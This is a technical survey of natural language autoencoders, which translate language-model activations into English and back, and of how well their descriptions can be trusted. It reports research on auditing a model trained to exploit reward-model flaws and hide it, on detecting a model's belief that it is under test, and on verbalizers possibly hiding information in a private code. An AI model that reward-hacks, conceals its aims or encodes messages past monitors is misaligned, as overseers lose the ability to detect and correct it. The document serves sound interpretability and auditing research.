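In the example where A and B always appear together, the merged feature may be the correct one. Every activation in that example is either zero or the sum of the two directions, so the activations give no evidence that the sum has two parts. A and B count as two concepts only because whoever wrote the example listed them separately. If the list instead has one concept that points along the sum, the merged feature scores 0 and the separate features score 0.5 each. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that polysemanticity depends on the reference concepts as well as the SAE.

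Whether the merged feature counts as monosemantic depends on the definition. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls a neuron polysemantic only if it is associated with several unrelated concepts, and allows that neurons active at the same time may represent aspects of one concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes an existing score based on whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. The merged feature would probably score highly, because every input that activates it contains both A and B. The description-length test also favours merging A and B, as it does any two features that occur together often enough.

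Experiments on the model could help settle the matter. If changing an activation along A's direction affects one kind of output, and changing it along B's affects another, then A and B are distinct in the model, however often they occur together in the text. But an activation with A and without B would be unlike any the model normally computes, so the model's response to it might be an artefact of the experiment.

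The choice matters most when new data contains one concept without the other. Suppose the SAE encodes and decodes with the merged direction, and a new activation contains only A. The SAE will reconstruct half of A and half of B, with a squared error of 0.5, and a reader will see evidence of B even though it is absent. With separate features, the SAE would reconstruct A exactly. For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann's formula for a good mental model counts the bits needed to describe future data, not the data already seen. By that standard, the merged feature is better only as long as A and B keep occurring together.

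## Text as the code: natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's features come without names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate a feature and work out which concept it matches, if any. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this step by using ordinary English in place of the learned dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. A language model called the verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a second one, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector.

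Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method in May 2026. Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*.

### From activation to text and back

Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The round trip in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Take an activation from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
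2. Multiply it by a fixed constant and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt, where it replaces the vector of a placeholder token.
3. Let the verbalizer write its description, which consists of a few short paragraphs.
4. Put the description into another fixed prompt and run it through the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.
5. Take the reconstructor's activation at the last token and apply a learned linear map and offset. The result is the reconstruction.

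The map in step 5 is necessary because the reconstructor reads a prompt containing a description, while the original activation came from reading the text itself. The constant in step 2 is large, around the 75th percentile of activation lengths in that layer. The researchers suspect that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and reaches the later layers that can interpret it, but they have not studied this carefully.

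If the activation is scaled to length 1, the description does not have to convey the activation's original length. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error depends only on the angle between the two vectors and equals 2 × (1 − cosine).

### Training the two models

A fresh copy of the model produces nonsense descriptions because it has never received a mid-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

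Claude wrote these summaries from the text alone, so they are guesses about what an activation might contain. The researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through the rest of training.

The main stage trains both models to reduce the squared error between the original activation and its reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activation from a description. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it outputs separate words, which can't change by small amounts. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with minus the squared error as the basic reward. Suppose it writes four descriptions of one activation, which lead to squared errors of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The average is 0.30, so training makes the first description more likely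 and the last one less likely.

Because this reward doesn't require readable text, the researchers add a penalty on the KL divergence between the verbalizer's word probabilities and a reference model's. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use the verbalizer after its warm start as the reference and multiply the divergence by 0.01. In some early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the descriptions become garbled even as the FVE rose.

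Each tenfold increase in training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. kitft's page for a released verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the training data. Others have obtained similar figures with the method. For example, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps.

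Chalnev used a different warm start for Qwen3-8B, training the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and to predict the tokens around them. After 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the average cosine between originals and reconstructions was about 0.8. For vectors of length 1, this means a squared error of about 0.4 and an FVE lower than 0.8. The exact FVE depends on the variance of the activations. If their average were zero, the variance would be 1 and the FVE would be about 0.6. If their average had a length of 0.6, the variance would be 0.64 and the FVE only about 0.38.

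Chalnev's descriptions are mostly guesses at the surrounding text. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description has Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev expects training to reinforce whatever the verbalizer does at the start, whether describing the text or guessing it, so the warm start may determine what kind of descriptions the trained verbalizer produces.

### How many bits a description holds

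Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit each description to under 500 tokens. At 17 bits per token, the figure for Llama's vocabulary, a description can hold at most 500 × 17 = 8,500 bits. The 17 bits are an assumption, since Anthropic has not published the size of Claude's vocabulary. The verbalizers released for open models write much shorter descriptions. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report an average of 130 tokens and a maximum of 150 in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*.

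| Description | Tokens | Ceiling at 17 bits per token | Estimate at 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest allowed by the 500-token limit | 500 | 8,500 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Average for the released verbalizers | 130 | 2,210 bits | 390 bits |

The last column assumes that a good language model could predict the descriptions about as well as Tan and colleagues' best model predicted English fiction. Nobody seems to have measured this. The descriptions are terse and full of quoted fragments, so the true figure may be several times higher. But not all of those bits describe the activation, because the verbalizer's wording is partly random and two differently worded descriptions of one activation may convey the same information.

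An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If they were independent Gaussians with equal variance, reaching an FVE of 0.752 would take at least 3,600 bits, but a 150-token description can hold at most about 2,550. The activations must therefore be much easier to compress than such numbers, as one would expect if most of their variance lies in a few directions.

Delisle and Tan found that a single direction can account for most of the variance in an SAE's input. An NLA could likewise get a high FVE by reconstructing a few high-variance directions well, even if it reconstructs the others poorly. Scaling every activation to length 1 stops a few extremely long ones from dominating the total variance, but some directions can still have far more variance than others.

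A 390-bit description would be less than half the size of the 986-bit SAE code in the earlier example, but its decoder is much larger. The reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B contains more than two thirds of a language model and takes up roughly 10 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while that SAE's dictionary takes up about half a gigabyte. The reconstructor can supply much that a short description leaves out, just as Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce a long passage of a novel from one vector.

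### What a reader can predict from the text

Chalnev tested whether descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. Across 1,000 activations, the reconstruction was closest to the right original 95.7% of the time. But picking one item out of 1,000 takes only ten bits, so this is an easy test for a text of 128 tokens. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar gap between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully.

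Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, each fitted to detect one property. A language model answered the same yes-or-no questions from the descriptions alone. The table gives accuracy for activations at the last token of each text.

| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the news story about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the sentence in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
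| Is the subject singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is the film review positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person in the biography male or female? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is the text in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The language score was close to chance because the verbalizer was trained only on English, and adding other languages raised it to 78.5%. The loss is clearest in arithmetic. When the model was given a multiplication with a two-digit answer, a probe could always find the first digit in the activation, but the description contained it only 52% of the time and never gave the whole answer correctly. NLAs are for people who don't know in advance what to look for, since a probe works better for those who do.

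Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they use the scores to compare NLAs rather than to show that NLAs are necessary.

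Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model fails to report even when it can read the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. Qwen read either the text itself or only descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. The larger model Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. The verbalizer that writes the descriptions is also a language model, so some of the improvement may come from its own inferences.

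More training did not always help. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. The verbalizer then kept getting better, for most of the run, at naming a word that a model had learned to conceal. But its descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or the method behind an answer to a maths problem, even as reconstruction improved. A short text can hold only some of the information, and training rewards including whatever reduces squared error most. A fact that matters to a reader may have little effect on that error, as with the narrow coordinate in the two-coordinate example.

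Some descriptions mention things the model never writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic, 2026) checked the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response for any suggesting that the model thought it was being tested. They found at least one for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and for less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

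Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried. They also steered the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations as it ran. Steering towards the idea of being tested raised the rate, and steering away lowered it. They still recommend the measure only for comparisons. In one safety test it detected fewer cases than the model's own open remarks about being tested, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

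### Editing the description

Because the reconstructor accepts any text, a researcher can change a description and see what the change does to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They then did the following:

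1. Replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description.
2. Run the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtract the first vector from the second.
3. Scale the difference to a chosen fraction of the activation's length.
4. Add it to the activation at the line break and let the model finish the couplet.

The subtraction makes the method less sensitive to the missing variance, because errors shared by both reconstructions cancel out. The method also keeps the model's original activation and adds only the difference to it.

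When the edit was at least half as long as the activation, it eliminated "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the overall success rate at about half. Some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried the stricter substitution test, replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", but they had trained that NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the model's rhyme planning. The description of Opus's activation may still have been right about the rhyme, because the chosen layer may not have been the one that mattered most.

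The edit inserted the word "mouse" into the text, so the vector might have made the model more likely to say "mouse" in any context. A follow-up experiment avoided this problem by having the user ask Opus for an odd number while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a single token at the end of the formula and steered with the average difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose its answer. But Opus's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

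### Finding a hidden motive

For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training data included fictional documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. According to the study, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit these supposed flaws and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models.

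The researchers trained an SAE and an NLA on the same layer, using general text without the fictional documents. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the model's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In successful runs, the NLA's descriptions labelled such habits as known reward-model biases.

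The comparison favours the NLA in one respect, because its verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model. The verbalizer's parameters therefore already contained what that model had learned from the fictional documents, while the SAE's parameters started without this information. An auditor could give an NLA the same advantage in a real investigation, but the result doesn't show that English is a better code than a dictionary when both decoders have the same information.

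The benefit had other limits. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the fictional documents, a simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. Explanations from an NLA trained at the usual depth, two thirds of the way through the model, did not mention reward models. Bazzani and Mossing made their NLA less dependent on the choice of layer by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, although the reconstructor still rebuilds only one layer's activations.

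The computation required is another obstacle, since the verbalizer has to write a paragraph for each activation. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out which positions in a conversation are worth describing. On three of their four datasets, describing only 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the conversation's structure, preserved 95.8% of the success rate from describing every position.

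### Adding and subtracting words

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of vectors, and Ayonrinde and colleagues require the explanations of its parts to add up in the same way. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA's descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. They used word analogies. For "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", they would subtract the activation for "Athens" from the one for "Greece", add the one for "Baghdad", and check whether the description of the result mentioned Iraq.

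They did this for about 30,000 combinations of words, with the released NLAs for four open models. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the target word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. "Baghdad" alone might suggest Iraq, so they also checked just the analogies where the description of the third word by itself never mentioned the target, and the success rate was still 77% to 82%.

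The verbalizers were not trained on such combined vectors, so this is good evidence that they respond to directions in the activation rather than to familiar activations as a whole. But the test covers only single words, and the result depends on where the activation comes from. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 54%, and at the role label after it, no model named the target more than 2% of the time.

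### Reuse on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. Training a new NLA for every fine-tuned version would be expensive, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how well the existing NLAs worked on fine-tuned versions. They used 20 versions of each of the four models, which had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The table shows the average change in FVE compared with the original model.

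| Model | Ordinary sentences | Prompts asking for the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

All these figures are calculated using the error divided by the original model's variance on ordinary sentences. An increase therefore means a smaller error, but the NLA may not explain more of the new model's own variance. The Llama versions did worst partly because fine-tuning had moved their activations furthest, but they also lost more FVE for a given amount of movement. Even so, their FVE stayed close to the original Qwen model's because Llama's NLA had started higher.

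Heavier training of a model can make its existing NLA useless. Qwen2.5-Coder had further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, largely code, which left it too different from Qwen2.5-7B for the original NLA to work. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring how far the activations have moved before reusing an NLA. This measurement takes much less compute than running the NLA.

Torrielli and colleagues checked whether the descriptions still revealed a fine-tuned model's secret word. In 12 models whose secret word was "moon", "ship" or "snow", the original verbalizers' descriptions included the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. The researchers gave models with different secrets the same prompts, none of which contained the words. At positions in these prompts, the descriptions included the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time.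 The verbalizer could not have inferred the word from the text, so it must have decoded it from the activations.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried to isolate what fine-tuning had changed. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models, often from tokens that come before the user's message, so the auditor doesn't need to think of a revealing question. The words "book" and "song" appeared for many models whatever their secret was, which inflated the success rate for the models whose secret word was one of these.

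Further training on such differences raised the share of descriptions naming the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% for new Qwen models, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

The method did less well on broader changes. An AI agent used each method's output to try to identify what had changed in three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad financial, medical or sporting advice, and was graded from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions usually began with a text's genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent mistook these repeated labels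 for the main finding. Anthropic's warm-start prompt to Claude had listed genre and format among its suggested features.

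## Whether accurate reconstruction makes a description true

The NLA that led an auditing agent to report on genre and format had an FVE of about 0.75 on the original Qwen model. A score like that makes the descriptions tempting to trust, and Anthropic told readers of its public announcement that they become more informative as reconstruction improves. But the step from an accurate reconstruction to a true account of the model needs four premises:

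1. A description that allows good reconstruction contains information about the activation.
2. The ordinary meaning of the text carries this information.
3. The claims that carry it are true.
4. The model uses what those claims describe.

Each premise can fail even if all those above it hold.

### Where the information is

The reconstructor receives only the description and a fixed prompt. If its FVE on new activations is well above 0, the descriptions must contain information about those activations, by the data processing inequality.

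A good reconstruction score doesn't prove that the information is spread through the text, and it is no evidence for a sentence that the reconstructor could do without. The released verbalizers usually write three paragraphs, the last of which is about the final token of the source. *Some observations about NLA explanations* proposes that this last paragraph matters most. A deletion test supported this, since removing the last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing both of the others had almost no effect. In *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming*, a small penalty on length during training made descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations about 40% shorter, with a fairly small drop in FVE.

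### Private codes and copying

The verbalizer could encode information in details that a reader would ignore, such as word order or the choice between synonyms. Cunningham's small autoencoders similarly encoded binary digits in slight deviations from 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this steganography and tested for it by altering descriptions before reconstruction. FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the text, shuffled its bullet points or translated it into French, and the drop did not grow during training. FVE fell substantially when they cut the description to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Both changes remove information, so they don't treat the loss as clear evidence of a hidden code.

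These results are evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but a code made of false claims would pass the same tests. For example, the library's false label "Cookery, volume 12" would still lead to the whaling novel after translation into French. The coherence test gives weak evidence that false claims can help reconstruction. Reconstruction got worse when rewriting removed pairs of contradictory claims, which can't both be true, but the rewriting may have removed some true claims as well.

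A better test of ordinary meaning uses a reader that took no part in the training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answer questions from descriptions alone. One test used 1,316 source texts, arranged in pairs that look alike but give different answers to some question, such as who lent the book in "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Guessing would give the right answer a probability of 0.5. With descriptions from just after the warm start, the geometric mean probability was between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on the model that the NLA described. Later in training it was between 0.68 and 0.82. Training therefore added a modest amount of specific information that an outside reader can understand.

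Researchers can also replace the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score from the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to that from an independent one, which could not have learned a private code. Lek and colleagues ran a similar test with a frozen reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B. Its score rose from 0.332 on descriptions written before training to 0.466 on those written 200 steps into training, so some of the improvement did not depend on a code the two models had developed together. But the reconstructor that kept training improved almost seven times as much on the new descriptions as on the old ones, so it had also adapted to the verbalizer's new way of writing.

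A description can also allow accurate reconstruction by quoting the source text. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model's layers, so if it receives the model's input, it can repeat much of the model's computation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of each source text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. They were studying an NLA whose verbalizer receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. That NLA had an FVE of about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for their ordinary NLA.

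A short quotation can therefore reach the lower end of the 0.6 to 0.8 range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for their NLAs, although the models differ. The quotation is true and clear, but an auditor who already has the source learns nothing from it. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider copying a major problem so far, because the NLA that quoted heavily did about as well as the ordinary one on most of their tests. A description also can't copy all of a long text, because it is limited to 500 tokens and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on contexts longer than that.

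### Checking the claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* requires each claim in a description to be true of the activation. Nobody can look up what an activation contains, so researchers usually check claims against the source text instead, but a claim can be true of one and false of the other. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions presented the user as a Russian speaker, which the prompt did not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. The claim about the user was probably a fair account of how the model was treating the prompt.

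Most unsupported claims can't be explained this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to extract checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and judge them. The source supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. False claims were usually still related to the subject, like the unmentioned king from the right dynasty.

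If false claims did nothing for reconstruction, training should gradually remove them. Researchers tested whether they help by deleting one claim at a time and measuring the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, however, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one, so some false claims were helping. The results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

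Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to trust themes over details, and to give more weight to a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens. When they compared descriptions across the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. Checking for repetition helps to filter out made-up details that change from one description to the next, but it can't reveal a consistent bias, such as the constantly recurring genre labels that misled the auditing agent.

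### Whether training makes descriptions more truthful

In Anthropic's tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as FVE rose. Lek and colleagues used the same method on three open models and found that the rate increased with FVE.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged each description's usefulness, truth and writing separately. To measure usefulness, it read only the description, answered questions about the source, such as its topic or tense, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates. To measure truth, it also read the source, split the description into single claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It had to quote the source to mark a claim as supported or contradicted, and it skipped predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation. To assess the writing, it counted defects from the description alone.

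One source text is about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong. But the description correctly states that the text reveals someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames look rather like the true one, so a reconstructor could get useful information from them.

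Lek and colleagues found the same mixture in all four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

| Model | Questions about the source answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

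The columns don't contradict each other because many of the questions are about general properties of the text, which a description can convey even if every name in it is wrong.

The disagreement over whether the false-claim rate rises may come from differences in the models and in the standards for counting claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted claims that were verifiably false, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the source doesn't support. If the source is a single sentence, like the one about Jonn Hart, almost any statement about the surrounding document is unsupported.

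The correlations that Lek and colleagues report between FVE and errors, from 0.78 to 0.96, also need careful interpretation. Their error index averages the relative growth in unsupported claims and in writing defects. If writing defects doubled while unsupported claims stayed level, the index would still rise from 1 to 1.5. Any two quantities that both grow during training will also correlate, whether or not one causes the other. But unsupported content did increase by up to 11 percentage points when measured separately. If the reward favoured truth, one would expect better reconstruction to bring fewer false claims, and neither team found this.

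### Starting from false summaries

Lek and colleagues cite an initialization study on Qwen2.5-7B that tests the link between reconstruction and truth more directly. Its researchers changed the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. In one version, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The main stage of training removed that sentence within the first 100 of its 780 steps. The sentence used part of the 150-token limit but carried no information, because it was the same for every activation.

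In another version, Claude wrote summaries that were false but related to the text. For example, its summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles placed the craft's origin in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims each NLA made about new texts.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
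| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, but one makes true claims about ten times as often as the other. Even the ordinary NLA became less truthful as its reconstruction improved.

The researchers suggest two explanations. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, even in summaries that were otherwise false, and this may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. The study covers one small model and 20,000 training documents, so larger NLAs may behave differently.

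### A true statement that earns nothing

Lek and colleagues also show that a true and informative statement can leave the reward unchanged. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Identifying it takes two bits, and the description "horizontal" supplies one by ruling out up and down.

The reconstructor must still output a single vector of length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. With no description, the same output gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. "Horizontal" therefore earns no reward. In general, for vectors of length 1,

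smallest average error = 2 − 2 × (length of the average of the remaining candidates)

The reward depends on which bit the description supplies. The right and left vectors average to zero. The description "right or up" also supplies one bit, but the average of those two vectors has a length of 0.71, so the error falls to 0.59.

A false description can give a lower reconstruction error than either. Suppose the verbalizer describes each of the four directions as a quarter turn counterclockwise from the true one, so it writes "up" when the activation points right. Once the reconstructor has learned to reverse this rotation, the error is zero.

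To reward statements like "horizontal", Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA, which changes the reconstructor's task:

1. Mix the activation with random noise.
2. Give the reconstructor the noisy activation and the description, and have it estimate the noise.
3. Do this at many noise levels, and reward the verbalizer when the total error is small.

In the four-direction example, suppose the activation points right and the noisy version, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). Right and up fit this almost equally well. Without a description, the best estimate of the activation at the noise level in Lek and colleagues' illustration is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the estimate to (0.91, 0) and cuts the error to 0.01. The description's total reward over all noise levels is about one bit, the amount of information it supplies.

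They trained Flow-NLAs for three models and compared them with NLAs that they had trained in the ordinary way.

| Model | Questions answered correctly, ordinary | Questions answered correctly, Flow-NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted, ordinary | Claims unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
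| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful and had fewer writing defects. The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward measures how much information a description carries, so the verbalizer that is always a quarter turn off would still get the full reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may favor unsupported wording, and that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

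### Lost abilities and rewards for truth

An NLA's descriptions can also lose true information during training. In Bazzani and Mossing's 12 training runs, the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or the method behind a maths answer. For the maths test, Qwen3-8B had to answer without writing out any working. A judge checked whether descriptions of the activation just before the answer named a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula.

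Other abilities stopped improving. Scores for guessing a blogger's age stayed flat after the first 100 steps, perhaps because the activations contain little information about age. Even Opus 4.8, working from the text, was much worse at inferring age than a book's period.

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for truth. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they trained for 50 more steps in which Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9 against the source text and four sampled continuations. The descriptions' claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had injected into the model.

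Applying such a reward throughout training worked less well. False claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA's description named the wrong universities, Berkeley and Loyola, while the description from the NLA trained with the reward throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting", which was true but uninformative.

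This kind of supervision makes truth a separate goal instead of relying on reconstruction to produce it, but it only covers claims the judge can check. Under Bazzani and Mossing's instructions, claims about the model's inner state neither earned nor lost points, even though auditors most want to rely on those claims. Lek and colleagues worry that checking against the source could pull descriptions away from what the activation alone reveals.

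### Identifying a state and explaining it

Even a true description of an activation may concern information that the later layers never use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't detect this, because it only requires a description to pick out the right activation. They imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. Replacing the claim about bad news with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would then change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

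Chalnev was similarly cautious about the finding that reconstructions usually picked out the right activation, taking it mostly as a sign that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good" (quoted in Denamganaï).

Šekrst and Geld read Anthropic's deletion tests the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning rather than truth. All the deleted claims were about the source text, so the tests did not cover claims about what the model was doing.

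Defenders of NLAs can reply that editing a description changes the model's behaviour. After researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", for example, Opus gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept this result, but point out that the evidence came from observing the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the edit may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. In that case, the result would show that the state affects the choice, but not that the state was a belief about rewards.

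Defenders can also point to cases in which other methods confirmed what the descriptions suggested. In one, researchers found training data that explained the Russian answers. In another, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool, and attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. These cases show that descriptions can lead investigators to correct explanations. But the researchers chose which cases to present, so they don't show how often descriptions mislead investigators.

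Auditors most want independent confirmation of claims about things like hidden goals or deception, where it is hardest to get. Šekrst and Geld argue that even the experiments with more realistic prompts don't show that the model believed it was being tested, because a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would have changed in the same way. They recommend that developers publish the false-claim rate alongside FVE and treat it as a minimum error rate for claims nobody can check.

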